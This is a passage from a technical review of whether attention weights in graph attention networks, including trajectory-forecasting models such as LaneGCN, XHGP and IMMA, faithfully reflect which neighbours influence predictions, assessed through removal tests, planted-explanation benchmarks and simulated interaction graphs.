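| 11, 12, 10 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
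| 1, 2, 0 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| −1, 0, −2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The test amounts to deletion in the first row and changes nothing in the last. Setting the van's score to zero in the last row would also raise its weight from 0.09 to 0.42, so the van would seem to matter more than the cyclist. A trained network could have any of these sets of scores, because GATv2 can add a constant that depends only on the target.

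This could explain some of the difference between the two networks. The last step in computing a GAT score is LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative scores, so setting one to zero changes it only a little. GATv2 applies LeakyReLU earlier, and nothing shrinks its negative scores afterwards. The test might therefore raise the weights of many GATv2 edges, which would lower the correlation even if the attention weights were a good guide to removal effects. Checking this would require the scores, or repeating the experiment with deleted edges.

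The test also uses attention to judge attention. If setting the score to zero changes neighbour $j$'s weight from $\alpha_j$ to $\alpha_j'$, the output of a single layer shifts by

$$(\alpha_j' - \alpha_j)\,(v_j - \bar{y}_{-j})$$

where $\bar{y}_{-j}$ is the weighted average of the other messages. A neighbour with a large weight has more weight to lose, so the attribution and the measured effect share a factor. Some correlation is therefore likely whatever the messages contain. The test isn't entirely circular, because changing A's score in the three-agent example would have no effect and so would count against attention. But it favours attention more than a test that changes the input would.

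Perturbing an edge leaves the agent at its other end in the graph, and that agent's information can still reach the target through a shared neighbour. A high correlation in these tests is evidence about how the network responds to changes in its attention. We can't infer from it what the forecast would be if the cyclist were absent.

### Planted explanations

Another kind of benchmark tests explanations without perturbation. Researchers build an artificial graph in which a known pattern determines each label, train a network on it, and check whether the explanation highlights that pattern.

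Shin and colleagues used two of these graphs. BA-Shapes has a random base graph of 300 nodes and 80 five-node patterns shaped like houses. The network has to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house or as part of the base graph, and the planted explanation is the edges of the house. In Infection, some nodes of a random graph are infected, and the label of a healthy node is its distance from the nearest infected one. The planted explanation is the path between the two nodes. The results below are AUROCs for separating planted edges from other edges in three-layer networks.

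| Attribution | GAT, BA-Shapes | GAT, Infection | GATv2, BA-Shapes | GATv2, Infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT | 0.959 | 0.998 | 0.962 | 0.863 |
| Layer average | 0.798 | 0.879 | 0.788 | 0.472 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.892 | 0.927 | 0.932 | 0.761 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.623 | 0.947 | 0.523 | 0.785 |
| GraphMask | 0.532 | 0.686 | 0.512 | 0.536 |

GATT beat these post-hoc methods in every column. FastDnX, which explains a simpler network trained to imitate the original, did better than GATT on BA-Shapes, scoring 0.99 for both GAT and GATv2. But on Infection it scored 0.66 for GAT and 0.51 for GATv2, so success on one planted pattern doesn't reliably predict success on another.

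Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, who designed the Infection benchmark, object to comparisons of this kind in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). The planted pattern determines the label, but the network may have found another way to predict it. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph networks, also warns that a model may not have used the supposed true explanation. *Zorro* (2021) compares collecting a true explanation to asking the trained model what it was thinking, which is impossible.

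This could happen on BA-Shapes. Shin and colleagues gave the network each node's number of edges as a feature, to make training easier. The top node of a house has two neighbours, which usually have three edges each. A bottom node usually has one neighbour with three edges and one with two. A network could therefore distinguish top from bottom by the edge counts of the node's two neighbours, without using the other four edges of the house. If it did, an explanation that listed only the edges to those neighbours would be faithful but would miss most of the planted edges.

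An explanation can also score well on the benchmark for the wrong reason. Most nodes in a house connect only to other nodes in the same house, so an explanation that favours nearby edges will find many of the planted ones. Shin and colleagues noticed that GATT strongly favoured the nearest edges even within a house, and linked this to a pitfall described by Faber and colleagues.

Some evidence supports planted explanations. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* compared explainers on BA-Shapes and two other datasets, and found that the methods best at recovering the planted patterns also tended to score well on necessity and sufficiency, so the networks probably used the patterns to some extent. But Zheng and colleagues' results on Tree-Grid, where more damaged patterns scored better, suggest that this doesn't always happen.

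Infection is a better test because a network that correctly predicts the distance to an infected node must have received information from that node. Shin and colleagues used only targets with a single shortest path to an infected node. The three-layer GATv2 classified 99.9% of test nodes correctly, but GATT scored only 0.863 on it. The GAT was less accurate, at 92.7%, but its attention was more informative, and GATT found its paths almost perfectly.

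Even so, the planted path captures only part of what the right answer depends on. To conclude that the nearest infection is three steps away, a network also has to rule out infection in every closer node. Removing an edge to a healthy neighbour wouldn't change the right answer, but infecting that neighbour would. A network that checks all of its neighbours might therefore have good reason to spread its attention widely, yet it would score worse on the benchmark for doing so. Similarly, a model's prediction for a car at a junction could depend on every approach being empty.

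### When learned attention finds the relevant nodes

Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019), in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, also used planted patterns, but they asked whether training directs attention to the right nodes. Their networks give each node one attention weight and pass only nodes with a high enough weight to the next layer. A GAT instead gives a weight to each edge and discards nothing.

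In the simplest task used by Knyazev and colleagues, a network counts the green nodes in a graph of red, green and blue ones, so its attention should go only to green nodes. When the network learned its attention in the usual way, from the counting task alone, the attention had an average AUROC of 0.67 for picking out green nodes, with a standard deviation of 0.31 between runs. The AUROC rose to 0.998 when they also trained the attention on the correct weights.

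The difference mattered most on graphs larger than those in training, where the network with ordinary learned attention was right 16% of the time, compared with 94% for the network trained on the correct weights. A similar network without attention was right 93% of the time, so learned attention made accuracy much worse.

High accuracy on familiar graphs didn't guarantee accurate attention. One version, which always kept a fixed share of the nodes, was 100% accurate on graphs of the training size, but its attention had an AUROC of only 0.79. Its accuracy was 11% on larger graphs. Likewise, a forecaster could do well at its usual junctions even if its attention doesn't reliably separate relevant agents from irrelevant ones.

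Knyazev and colleagues trace much of the problem to the attention parameters' starting values. They trained the counting network 100 times from random starting points and found that it succeeded only when the attention began close to the right answer. They never saw a network recover from a bad start without supervision. They attribute this to the fact that a node's attention weight multiplies its gradient, so a node that starts with little attention contributes little to learning, and the network is unlikely to learn that the node matters. GAT gradients contain the same factor, so GATs could have a similar problem, though these experiments didn't test them.

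These results concern whether attention matches the task. Attention that matches the task poorly can still be faithful to the network's computation. If a network discards green nodes and then miscounts, its attention weights correctly show which nodes it discarded.

Knyazev and colleagues took networks without attention, removed one node at a time and recorded the change in output. When the task was to count green nodes, these changes identified the green nodes with an AUROC above 0.99. In the harder task of counting triangles, the AUROC for identifying the relevant nodes was between 0.77 and 0.79.

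They then used the removal effects as training targets for the attention in a second network. This method needs no planted answer, and it raised the attention's AUROC to 0.999 for green nodes and 0.88 for triangles. The colour-counting network was now right 90% of the time on larger graphs. So training can make a network's attention resemble removal effects, although here the effects came from a different network.

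### Attention over types of relation

If attention depends on the starting point, researchers need to train a network many times before drawing conclusions from its attention weights. Jiang, Ding and colleagues trained HAN, a network with two levels of attention, 100 times. For each meta-path, or type of connection, a GAT layer combines a node's neighbours. A second attention layer then weights the meta-paths, and people often take those weights to show which type of relation matters.

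Their measure, Meta-Path Attention–Explanation Alignment (MP-AEA), compares the second set of weights with gradients. For each test node, they added up the sizes of the gradients with respect to the features in each meta-path and converted the totals into shares. They then averaged each meta-path's shares over all test nodes to get its importance score for that training run. MP-AEA is the rank correlation between a meta-path's attention weight and its importance score over the 100 runs.

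The table gives Kendall's τ for HAN and for HAN-GCN, a version that replaces the attention between neighbours with a fixed average.

| Network | ACM (papers) | DBLP (authors) | IMDB (films) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| HAN-GCN | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

HAN's attention correlated well with the gradients on IMDB but not on DBLP, where the correlation was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.43). Jiang and colleagues suggest that the two levels of attention interfere. HAN can select useful neighbours within a meta-path even when it gives the meta-path little weight, so that weight does not fully reflect their influence. On DBLP, removing the attention between neighbours raised the correlation to 0.60, which fits this explanation. On ACM, however, removing it made almost no difference.

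The measure compares training runs, so it doesn't show whether attention and gradients rank the meta-paths the same way within a run. Suppose three runs give one of two meta-paths attention weights of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and gradient shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The correlation is 1, even though attention ranks that meta-path first in every run and gradients rank it second. If every run instead gives a meta-path about 90% of both attention and importance, the small differences between runs may be noise, and the correlation could be near zero even though the rankings agree. The DBLP figure shows that the two quantities don't vary together across runs, but not that attention gives the most weight to the wrong meta-path.

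Each dataset also had only two meta-paths. On IMDB, for example, one links films that share an actor and the other links films that share a director. The two weights sum to one, so both meta-paths have the same correlation and each dataset provides a single comparison. Ranking a car's six neighbours is harder than ranking two meta-paths.

Gradients are also an imperfect reference. HAN multiplies each meta-path's vector by its attention weight, so the same weight appears as a factor in the gradient. This creates some agreement by construction, as in the GATT test, so the lack of agreement on DBLP is more striking than the agreement on IMDB. Even perfect agreement with gradients wouldn't establish that either measure matches the effect of removing a meta-path.

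Jiang and colleagues also replaced the learned meta-path weights with fixed ones. On ACM and DBLP, putting all the attention on the better meta-path almost matched the original performance, while putting it all on the other made performance much worse. The choice of meta-path therefore matters on DBLP, even though HAN's attention there doesn't follow the gradients. On IMDB, HAN-GCN put nearly all its attention on one meta-path but performed better when the two had equal weight. This network also had the highest correlation, 0.86, so its attention may have accurately shown which relation it relied on. But anyone who took the weights as evidence about films would have wrongly dismissed the other relation as useless.

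## Removing agents from trajectory-prediction models

Trajectory forecasters allow a more direct test than citation graphs do. Researchers can delete a car from a recorded scene, run the model again and measure how many metres the predicted path moves. If attention weights show influence, deleting agents with large weights should move the path further than deleting agents with small ones.

### Attention and the predicted path

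Hazard, Bhagat and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *Importance is in your attention* and concluded that attention is a good indicator of importance. They work at Motional, a self-driving car company, and wanted a low-compute way to identify the road users to which a car's motion planner should devote the most computation.

Researchers trained LaneGCN, a forecaster that combines a graph of lanes with a graph of agents, on the nuPlan driving dataset. In 2,000 random validation scenes, they ranked the other agents by attention, removed the agent at a given rank, and measured how much this changed the predicted 8-second path of the recording car (the ego vehicle). They then correlated the change with the removed agent's attention value.

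| Agent removed | Correlation with change in path | Correlation with change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attention | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Second highest | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Third highest | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| All agents | 0.20 | 0.12 |

These figures correct an apparent mistake in the paper. It lists the first correlation as 0.477 and the matching R-squared as 0.128, but R-squared here should be the square of the correlation, 0.228. That number appears in the next column as the correlation with the change in error. Every row has the same pattern, so the two middle columns are almost certainly swapped. If so, attention accounts for about 23% of the variation in path change for the top agent, 12% for the second and 4% for the third. It accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the change in error.

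What Hazard and colleagues call attention is also different from a GAT's attention weight. LaneGCN's agent layer has no softmax. It computes

$$y_i = x_i\mathbf{W}_0 + \sum_j g(x_i, x_j)$$

where $g$ is a vector that a small network produces from the features of both agents and their relative position. The importance score is the length of that vector, $\lVert g(x_i,x_j)\rVert$, so it is a message norm. Hazard and colleagues normalise the scores only afterwards, for their statistics.

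In this layer, removing agent $j$ shifts the sum by exactly $-g(x_i,x_j)$, so the score equals the size of the shift. In a GAT, removing an agent increases the remaining weights, which is why removing A in the three-agent example has no effect even though A's weighted message is the longest. A good result for LaneGCN therefore doesn't show that the score works with softmax weights. Hazard and colleagues also define their score for transformers, where it equals the weighted-message norm up to a factor shared by all neighbours, but they tested it only on LaneGCN.

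Given this advantage, a correlation of 0.48 is modest. One reason may be that removing an agent also changes the first of LaneGCN's two agent layers, while the score comes only from the second. Normalising may also have weakened the correlation. An agent that supplies half of a very small total gets the same normalised value as one that supplies half of a large total, although removing the latter agent should move the path much further.

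The correlations also compare agents across scenes, so they don't measure how accurate the ranking is within any one scene. HAN's correlations across training runs have the same limitation. Hazard and colleagues came closer to a within-scene comparison by plotting the distribution of path changes for each rank, but they didn't report averages.

They interpret the fall in correlation from 0.48 to 0.21 as evidence that the model gives the most attention to the most important agents. But removing the agent with the third-highest attention could have a large effect that still correlates poorly with its attention, because a correlation measures only how closely two quantities vary together. Attention weights also sum to one, so the third-highest can't exceed one third. This gives it less room to vary, which alone tends to lower a correlation.

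Removing an agent usually barely changed the predicted path. Hazard and colleagues measured the direction from the ego vehicle to its last predicted position, and the median change was 0.002 radians, or about 10 centimetres sideways at 50 metres. In 80% of cases the change was at most 0.01 radians. The largest was 0.283 radians (16 degrees), and they note that big changes occurred when the most likely path switched at a fork or into an adjacent lane. Direction is an incomplete measure, because a car that stops 20 metres earlier on the same line hasn't changed direction. The distances between paths were mostly under 3 metres, though some reached 20. Pearson correlations are sensitive to such outliers, so a few scenes could account for much of the 0.48 correlation.

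The test may also be too coarse to distinguish between rankings based on quite different scores. In half of the scenes, at least one agent's normalised value changed by 0.37 or more between the two layers. Yet the correlation was about the same whether Hazard and colleagues used the maximum over the layers (0.52), the average (0.50) or the last layer (0.51). They consider this a sign that the method is robust.

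They also found that attention was highest for agents directly in front of the ego vehicle and very low for those behind. Most drivers would agree with this, but simply ranking agents by how closely they are in front of the vehicle might work just as well. Without a comparison to that baseline, it's hard to know how much the message norms add.

### Models that hardly use their neighbours

If removing the top agent usually has little effect, the model may make little use of any agent. *You mostly walk alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) investigated this in several forecasters from 2020, including Trajectron++ and PECNet.

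They computed Shapley values for the target's own past and for each neighbour. They removed a neighbour by cutting its edge to the target, though in a two-layer GAT the neighbour's information could still reach the target by other routes. They removed the target's past by replacing it with a stationary track. They divided the prediction error among the agents, so the values measure influence on accuracy, not on the output itself.

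Neighbours differ from scene to scene, so averaging each one's value over a dataset makes no sense. Makansi and colleagues instead took the most helpful neighbour in each scene and averaged over scenes. They call the result the social interaction score:

$$\phi_{\mathcal{T}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{j \in \mathcal{T}} \phi(x_j)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of neighbours, and a positive $\phi(x_j)$ means that neighbour $j$ made the forecast more accurate.

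The score was close to zero on three standard benchmarks: ETH-UCY (pedestrians), SDD (people and vehicles on a university campus) and nuScenes (driving in Boston and Singapore). Makansi and colleagues then added a random agent from another time or scene, which should contribute nothing. Its contribution was almost identical to that of the real neighbours, even though the comparison favours the real neighbours by using only the one that contributed most in each scene.

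In professional basketball, by contrast, neighbours contributed clearly more than a random agent did on SportVU, a dataset that records the positions of the ten players and the ball. Removing all the neighbours at once led to the same conclusion. Each cell below shows the average displacement error with neighbours and then without them. Trajectron++Edge is Makansi and colleagues' own variant, which gives each neighbour a separate edge instead of merging all neighbours of the same type.

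| Model | ETH-UCY | SDD | nuScenes | SportVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.30 / 0.31 | 1.35 / 1.35 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 4.86 / 6.62 |
| Trajectron++Edge | 0.30 / 0.30 | 1.39 / 1.39 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 4.78 / 7.49 |
| PECNet | – | 9.29 / 9.28 | – | 7.95 / 9.78 |

PECNet's error at the final position on SportVU was 17.38 with or without neighbours. PECNet predicts an endpoint first and then the path to it, so the neighbours evidently affected only the path.

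Makansi and colleagues conclude that the models use only the target's past on the three standard benchmarks, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that neighbours didn't make the forecasts more accurate on average. A neighbour could move the predicted path by half a metre in every scene, towards the truth in half the scenes and away from it in the rest, and the average error might hardly change. Averages can also hide rare interactions. If neighbours improved one forecast in 200 by a metre and didn't affect the rest, the average error would fall by only 0.005 metres, which might not show in results rounded to two decimal places.

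The social interaction score solves part of this problem. If one neighbour improves the prediction and another worsens it equally, removing both leaves accuracy unchanged, but the score still records the helpful one. A score near zero is therefore good evidence that helpful neighbours were rare or weak. The score doesn't measure harmful neighbours, because taking the maximum discards them.

They add that a small Shapley value doesn't rule out that the neighbours influenced the target in the real world, since the model may not have learned to use that influence. The basketball results support this caution by showing that the same designs can learn to use neighbours when doing so improves predictions enough on the training data.

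### Attention weights in such a model

Softmax assigns attention weights to neighbouring agents even when they have no effect on the forecast, so an attention map could show a large weight on one pedestrian when the forecast depends entirely on the target's past trajectory.

An engineer could notice this from a large weight on the target itself. But in a common design described by Makansi and colleagues, the target's history goes straight to the decoder, separately from the neighbours' information. Training then doesn't have to lower the neighbours' weights, because the decoder can ignore the weighted sum of their information.

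The weights may also be somewhat arbitrary. If the summed messages hardly affect the error, neither do changes to the weights, so training does little to move them from their starting values. Knyazev and colleagues found that starting values mattered a great deal even in tasks where attention was essential.

A simple precaution before interpreting any weights is to remove all the neighbours and report how far the forecast moves. This should be done for each scene, because a dataset average can overstate or understate the neighbours' influence in a particular one. In one basketball scene that Makansi and colleagues examined, almost all of the contribution came from the target's past. In another, a counter-attack, three players and the ball contributed most and the past mattered relatively little. Ranking the other players would be useful only in the second scene.

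### Comparing attention with other explanations

Carrasco and colleagues reported that attention looked similar to integrated gradients in SCOUT, a graph-attention forecaster, but this agreement may partly result from the model's design. They applied integrated gradients to the edge weights, which are based on the distance between two agents. In the equations for SCOUT's attention layer, an edge weight enters the attention score but not the message. The gradient of the layer's output $y$ with respect to neighbour $j$'s score is $\alpha_j(v_j - y)$, where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is the message, so the attention weight is a factor in both quantities that they compared.

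SCOUT also has skip connections, which neither kind of drawing shows, and the error rose by 30% when Carrasco and colleagues removed them.

Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues extended this work in *Towards Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Representations* (2022) with a model called XHGP. Its graph contains lane segments as well as vehicles and pedestrians. One level of attention assigns weights to the neighbours within each type of relation, such as pedestrian to vehicle, and a second level assigns weights to the types. The model receives two seconds of movement from nuScenes and predicts ten possible paths for the next six seconds.

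The formula they give for the first level is

$$e_{ij} = \mathbf{a}^{\top}\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(\left[\mathbf{W}z_i \,\|\, \mathbf{W}z_j\right]\right)$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the encoded histories. It resembles GATv2, but here the matrix acts on each agent separately, so the score is one number from the target plus one from the neighbour. If the code follows the formula, the target's number cancels in the softmax, so the target's own features have no effect on how the first layer divides attention among a given set of neighbours. This may do little harm if the model describes each neighbour's position relative to the target, but it is an odd property for weights that are supposed to show an interaction.

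Carrasco Limeros and colleagues compared XHGP's attention with GNNExplainer. In drawings of a busy city-centre scene, the two methods marked similar interactions as important, though GNNExplainer responded more to all interactions with the target. They also tested both methods numerically, keeping the parts of the graph that scored at least 0.8 and counting a prediction as changed if it moved by 2 metres or more.

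| Method | Changed after removing the important parts (higher is better) | Changed after keeping only the important parts (lower is better) | Share of graph left out of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

They remark that the methods scored similarly, but by their own definitions both did very badly on the second test, since the parts marked as important almost never reproduced the forecast. The column may instead give the share of predictions that stayed the same, in which case both did very well. The paper doesn't discuss the figures, so it's hard to tell which reading is right. Attention's better result on the first test is also weak evidence, because its explanations contained 36% of the graph and GNNExplainer's contained 19%. Removing nearly twice as much would probably change more predictions even if the parts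 were chosen at random, and the comparison has no random baseline.

The cut-off may also be a problem. If Carrasco Limeros and colleagues applied it to first-level weights, at most one neighbour per relation type could pass, and a lone pedestrian would always pass because its weight would be 1.

Unlike XHGP's attention weights, GNNExplainer can explain each predicted path separately. At a T-junction, it marked the crossing pedestrians as most important for a predicted right turn, and gave more importance to the surrounding cars for a predicted path straight ahead. XHGP computes its attention weights before it decodes any path, so all ten predictions share one set of weights.

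Carrasco Limeros and colleagues also edited scenes to see how the forecasts changed. When they rerouted a bicycle across the target's path and removed the vehicle ahead, the target slowed sharply in most of the ten predictions and turned right in the rest. When they placed a stopped vehicle in front of the target, the target turned right instead of going straight in most predictions. These results show that the model can respond to other agents, but they come from a few hand-picked scenes. They also didn't compare the size of each response with the attention weight on the agent responsible, which would have tested the claim directly.

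Over the whole dataset, the other agents mattered much less to accuracy than the lanes. Hiding all the other agents raised the average error from 1.27 to 1.38 metres, while hiding all the lanes raised it to 2.72. Hiding a random 5% of the agents' frames raised the error to 1.30, more than a quarter of the increase from hiding the agents completely. That seems a lot for so little missing information, and it may be partly because the model wasn't trained on tracks with such gaps.

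As in SCOUT, agents that took no part in the manoeuvre, such as pedestrians on the pavement, received strong attention. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues suggest that these agents marked the edges of the road, because the graph described lanes only by their centre lines. If they are right, adding the road edges to the graph should reduce both the attention to these agents and the effect of removing them.

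### Removal tests in 2026

The models that Makansi and colleagues, Hazard and colleagues and Carrasco Limeros and colleagues studied are now several years old, and later forecasters make more use of their neighbours. Jost and colleagues extended Makansi and colleagues' method to five of them. Their results for QEANet, where removing every other agent raised the error by 6%, were at the low end. These are the average errors in metres for the other four:

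| Model | Dataset | All agents | Only helpful agents | No other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop | Waymo | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

(The two datasets measure error over different periods, and BeTop predicts two targets jointly, so only comparisons within a row are safe.)

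Removing the other agents raised prediction error by 24% to 28% on Waymo, a large set of driving recordings. Ranking those agents could be useful for a forecaster that depends on them this much.

Jost and colleagues argue that models no longer ignore neighbouring agents, but that the effects of helpful and harmful ones nearly cancel out. This fits QEANet and LAformer but not MTR. In MTR, the other agents together reduced the error by 0.193 metres, and excluding the harmful ones reduced it by only another 0.005 metres, well within the variation between training runs. EDA's results are similar to MTR's, and BeTop's fall between these two patterns.

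They also tried to make the models more selective by adding a module that limits how much information passes from neighbours. Errors fell in QEANet, MTR and EDA, but when they compared separately trained copies of MTR, the copies still disagreed about which agents helped. A single copy of QEANet gave consistent results over repeated runs, so the disagreement comes from training, not from randomness in the forecasts. They cite Jain and Wallace's results as a reason to use Shapley values instead of attention weights, but didn't test attention weights.

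Removing agents in groups can give a different answer from removing them one at a time, as in the three-agent example. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, deleted agents that people had labelled as irrelevant to the driver, and this changed the forecasting error by 25% to 38%. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) objects that the labellers judged each agent separately while the test removed several together, which can expose effects that no single agent has. The same could happen with attention, since ten agents with a weight of 0.02 each may be negligible individually but together have a fifth of the total weight.

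Some of the newest tests concern vision-language-action models, which take camera images and can produce a written explanation as well as a path. The experiments address the same question, although these models aren't graph attention networks. *What Do They See?* (2026) removes objects from the images one at a time in 210 scenes. The model samples several paths for each image, and the paper ranks objects by how far removing them moves the mean path. This measure can miss important changes. If half the sampled paths pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their mean goes straight through it, and removing the obstacle might leave the mean where it was.

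*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object that the model's written reasoning names as relevant, keeps the car's past movement the same, and has the model produce new reasoning and a new path. If the new reasoning no longer mentions a removed pedestrian but the path stays the same, the original explanation probably misdescribed what the path depended on, unless something else in the scene was enough to produce the same path.

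The paper reports each shift relative to the shift from blanking the cameras, because some models depend on the images more than others. A test of graph attention could similarly remove the agent with the largest weight and compare the resulting shift with the shift from removing every neighbour. It would need to report both distances as well as the ratio, because a ratio of 80% could mean a shift of only 1.6 centimetres out of 2.

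## Tests where the true influences are known or labelled

Removal tests can't show whether an agent affected anyone on the road, so researchers need a record of who influenced whom. They can get one by simulating agents under a rule they wrote, or by asking people to label the agents that mattered in a recording. They then compare a trained model's attention weights with this record.

### What a match or a mismatch means

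Suppose a simulated robot follows a leader and ignores a bystander, and a model predicts the robot's path. Researchers compare the model's attention with the record, then remove each of the other two robots from the input. There are four simple outcomes:

| Largest attention weight | Removal that moves the forecast | Attention matches the record | Attention is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Leader | Yes | Yes |
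| Leader | Bystander | Yes | No |
| Bystander | Bystander | No | Yes |
| Bystander | Leader | No | No |

Comparing weights with the record fills in the third column but not the fourth. If attention is highest on the bystander, the weights may misrepresent a model that learned the right rule, or accurately represent a model that learned a wrong one. Only a removal test on the same model can distinguish the two. (Planted explanations in benchmark graphs have the same limitation.)

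A match is more informative when nobody could predict the robot's path without the leader and the model predicts it well. In that case, the model must be using information about the leader, although that information may reach the prediction by a route that the weights don't show.

### Recovering springs and charges

The best-known test of this kind comes from *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* (Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues, 2018), whose model, NRI, uses discrete edge types instead of attention weights. An encoder uses the objects' trajectories to infer the type of the edge between each pair of objects, and a decoder uses these types to predict the next positions, with a separate small network for each type. Training improves the predictions without using the correct types.

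The tests used three simulated systems. In the first, a spring joins each pair of particles with a probability of one half. In the second, the particles are charged, and each pair either attract or repel each other. In the third, about half the pairs of oscillators interact. Guessing would be right about half the time in all three. The table gives the percentage of edge types that each method recovered.

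| Method | Springs | Charged particles | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRI, 5 objects | 99.9 | 82.1 | 96.0 |
| NRI, 10 objects | 98.4 | 70.8 | 75.7 |
| Correlation between paths, 5 objects | 52.4 | 55.8 | 62.8 |
| Encoder trained on the correct types, 5 objects | 99.9 | 95.0 | 99.7 |

A model can therefore recover hidden interactions from movement alone, at least in small systems with simple rules. *Neural Relational Inference with Efficient Message Passing Mechanisms* (2021) uses the same three systems and also measures relation recovery separately from prediction error.

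These edge types describe the kind of interaction and don't rank influence. All the charged particles affect one another, so the score on that system measures whether the model correctly identifies the kind of interaction. An edge type also selects the function that computes a message, whereas an attention weight scales the message.

Kipf and colleagues trained their model to predict ten steps ahead to keep the decoder from ignoring the edges. A particle's velocity hardly changes over a single time step, so a decoder that ignores the other particles predicts almost as well as one that uses them, but over ten steps it is clearly less accurate. The forecasting models that Makansi and colleagues studied had a similar weakness, since the target's own past accounted for nearly all of their accuracy on standard benchmarks.

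Good forecasts don't guarantee correct edges. On the five charged particles, NRI got 18% of the edge types wrong, yet compared with using the true edges, its prediction error was only 1% higher at one step and 24% higher at twenty. Kipf and colleagues explain that distant particles interact too weakly for these mistakes to matter much. An accuracy score counts mistakes about distant and close pairs equally, so it can make a model look worse than it is.

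Knowing the dynamics perfectly doesn't guarantee that the encoder will infer the correct edges. When the researchers replaced the learned decoder with the true simulator, the encoder recovered only 59.6% of the charged particles' edge types. They attribute this to unstable gradients in the simulation.

### Scoring graph attention against a known graph

Sun, Kauvar and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction Modeling with Multiplex Attention*, scored a GAT's attention on simulated groups of five agents. Each agent follows one other agent, heading for that agent's current position while avoiding collisions. The models receive 24 time steps of movement and predict the next ten. The attention is counted as correct for an agent if the largest weight falls on the agent it is following.

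The GAT, combined with a recurrent network, picked the right leader 22.0% of the time when the agents moved twice as fast as in training, and 21.9% when they had half the space. Its attention was therefore about as good as guessing, which would be right 25% of the time among the four other agents, or 20% if the largest weight can also fall on the agent itself. Sun and colleagues' model, IMMA, scored 78.8% and 81.4% in the same two tests.

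The GAT's attention may still have been faithful. In the original environment, the GAT's average forecasting error was 0.306, compared with 0.139 for IMMA and 0.241 for a plain network that took every agent's coordinates as one long list. A GAT that forecasts this badly may never have learned who follows whom, and near-random weights could then describe it accurately. Removing each leader from the GAT's input would help to settle whether its attention was faithful.

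Softmax alone can't explain the GAT's result, because IMMA also uses softmax to divide attention among the other agents. Even a version of IMMA with only one set of weights found the right leader 80.6% of the time in the smaller space. IMMA infers its weights from the observed history and keeps them fixed throughout the forecast. Its decoder first encodes each agent separately, so information can pass between agents only through the weighted edges. This may be why IMMA's weights are more meaningful, though the two models differ in too many ways to be sure.

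Sun and colleagues also edited IMMA's weights to give an agent a different leader. That agent's predicted path turned towards the new leader, and the other agents' predictions stayed the same. A similar edit to an earlier model, RFM, produced unrealistic turns and made the other agents' predictions worse. This is direct evidence that IMMA's forecasts depend on its weights, although it comes from a few selected examples.

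The record of influences in this simulation is also incomplete. It lists only leaders, but an agent that cuts across the target's path also affects the target, which has to avoid it. A model that gave this agent the largest weight would score lower, even though the influence is real.

In a more recent comparison, *Collective Behavior Clone with Visual Attention via Neural Interaction Graph Prediction*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated flocks of three to nine robots that follow a leader in formation. Each robot responds to neighbours within a certain range, to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours, or to those it can see. The table shows how well each method recovered these connections. Precision is the percentage of predicted edges that were real, and recall is the percentage of real edges that the method found.

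| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVAE, the study's own model | 91.2 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
| dNRI, a version of NRI with changing edges | 84.6 | 53.5 | 65.5 |
| Correlation between velocities | 67.9 | 58.4 | 62.7 |
| GAT | 49.9 | 62.2 | 55.4 |
| NRI | 61.3 | 39.0 | 47.6 |
| IMMA | 26.2 | 32.7 | 29.1 |

Half of the edges inferred from the GAT were wrong, and simply correlating the robots' velocities gave better results. However, Li and colleagues don't explain how they converted attention weights into edges. A fixed cut-off would suit some groups better than others, because an equal share of attention among the other robots is 0.5 in a group of three but 0.125 in a group of nine. They also didn't remove robots from the GAT's input, so we can't tell whether the errors came from the attention weights or from the model itself.

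IMMA's poor result here suggests that these scores depend heavily on the simulation. Its softmax may suit agents that each follow one leader better than flocks in which a robot responds to several neighbours. In both studies, the researchers' own model came first on a simulation they designed.

### One number per neighbour in zebrafish

Heras, Romero-Ferrero and colleagues (2019), in *Deep attention networks reveal the rules of collective motion in zebrafish*, built a model whose weights are easier to interpret. They filmed groups of 60 to 100 young zebrafish and trained the model to predict whether a fish would turn left or right one second later. The inputs are the fish's own movement and that of its 25 nearest neighbours. The output is

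$$z = \sum_i \omega_i\,\Pi_i, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{W_i}{\sum_j W_j}$$

The pairwise term $\Pi_i$ is a single number, positive if neighbour $i$ makes a right turn more likely and negative if it makes a left turn more likely. A separate network computes a positive number $W_i$, and dividing $W_i$ by its sum over all neighbours gives the attention weight $\omega_i$. The probability of a right turn is $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

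This design avoids several of the problems with GATs. It has one layer, so no neighbour's message contains information from the others' messages. No decoder follows the sum, and the message is one number with a fixed meaning. The weight depends on only four quantities (the speeds of the two fish and the neighbour's position in two dimensions), so researchers can plot it. The removal formula for a single layer also applies exactly, with $\Pi_i$ as the message, if no other fish takes the removed fish's place among the 25.

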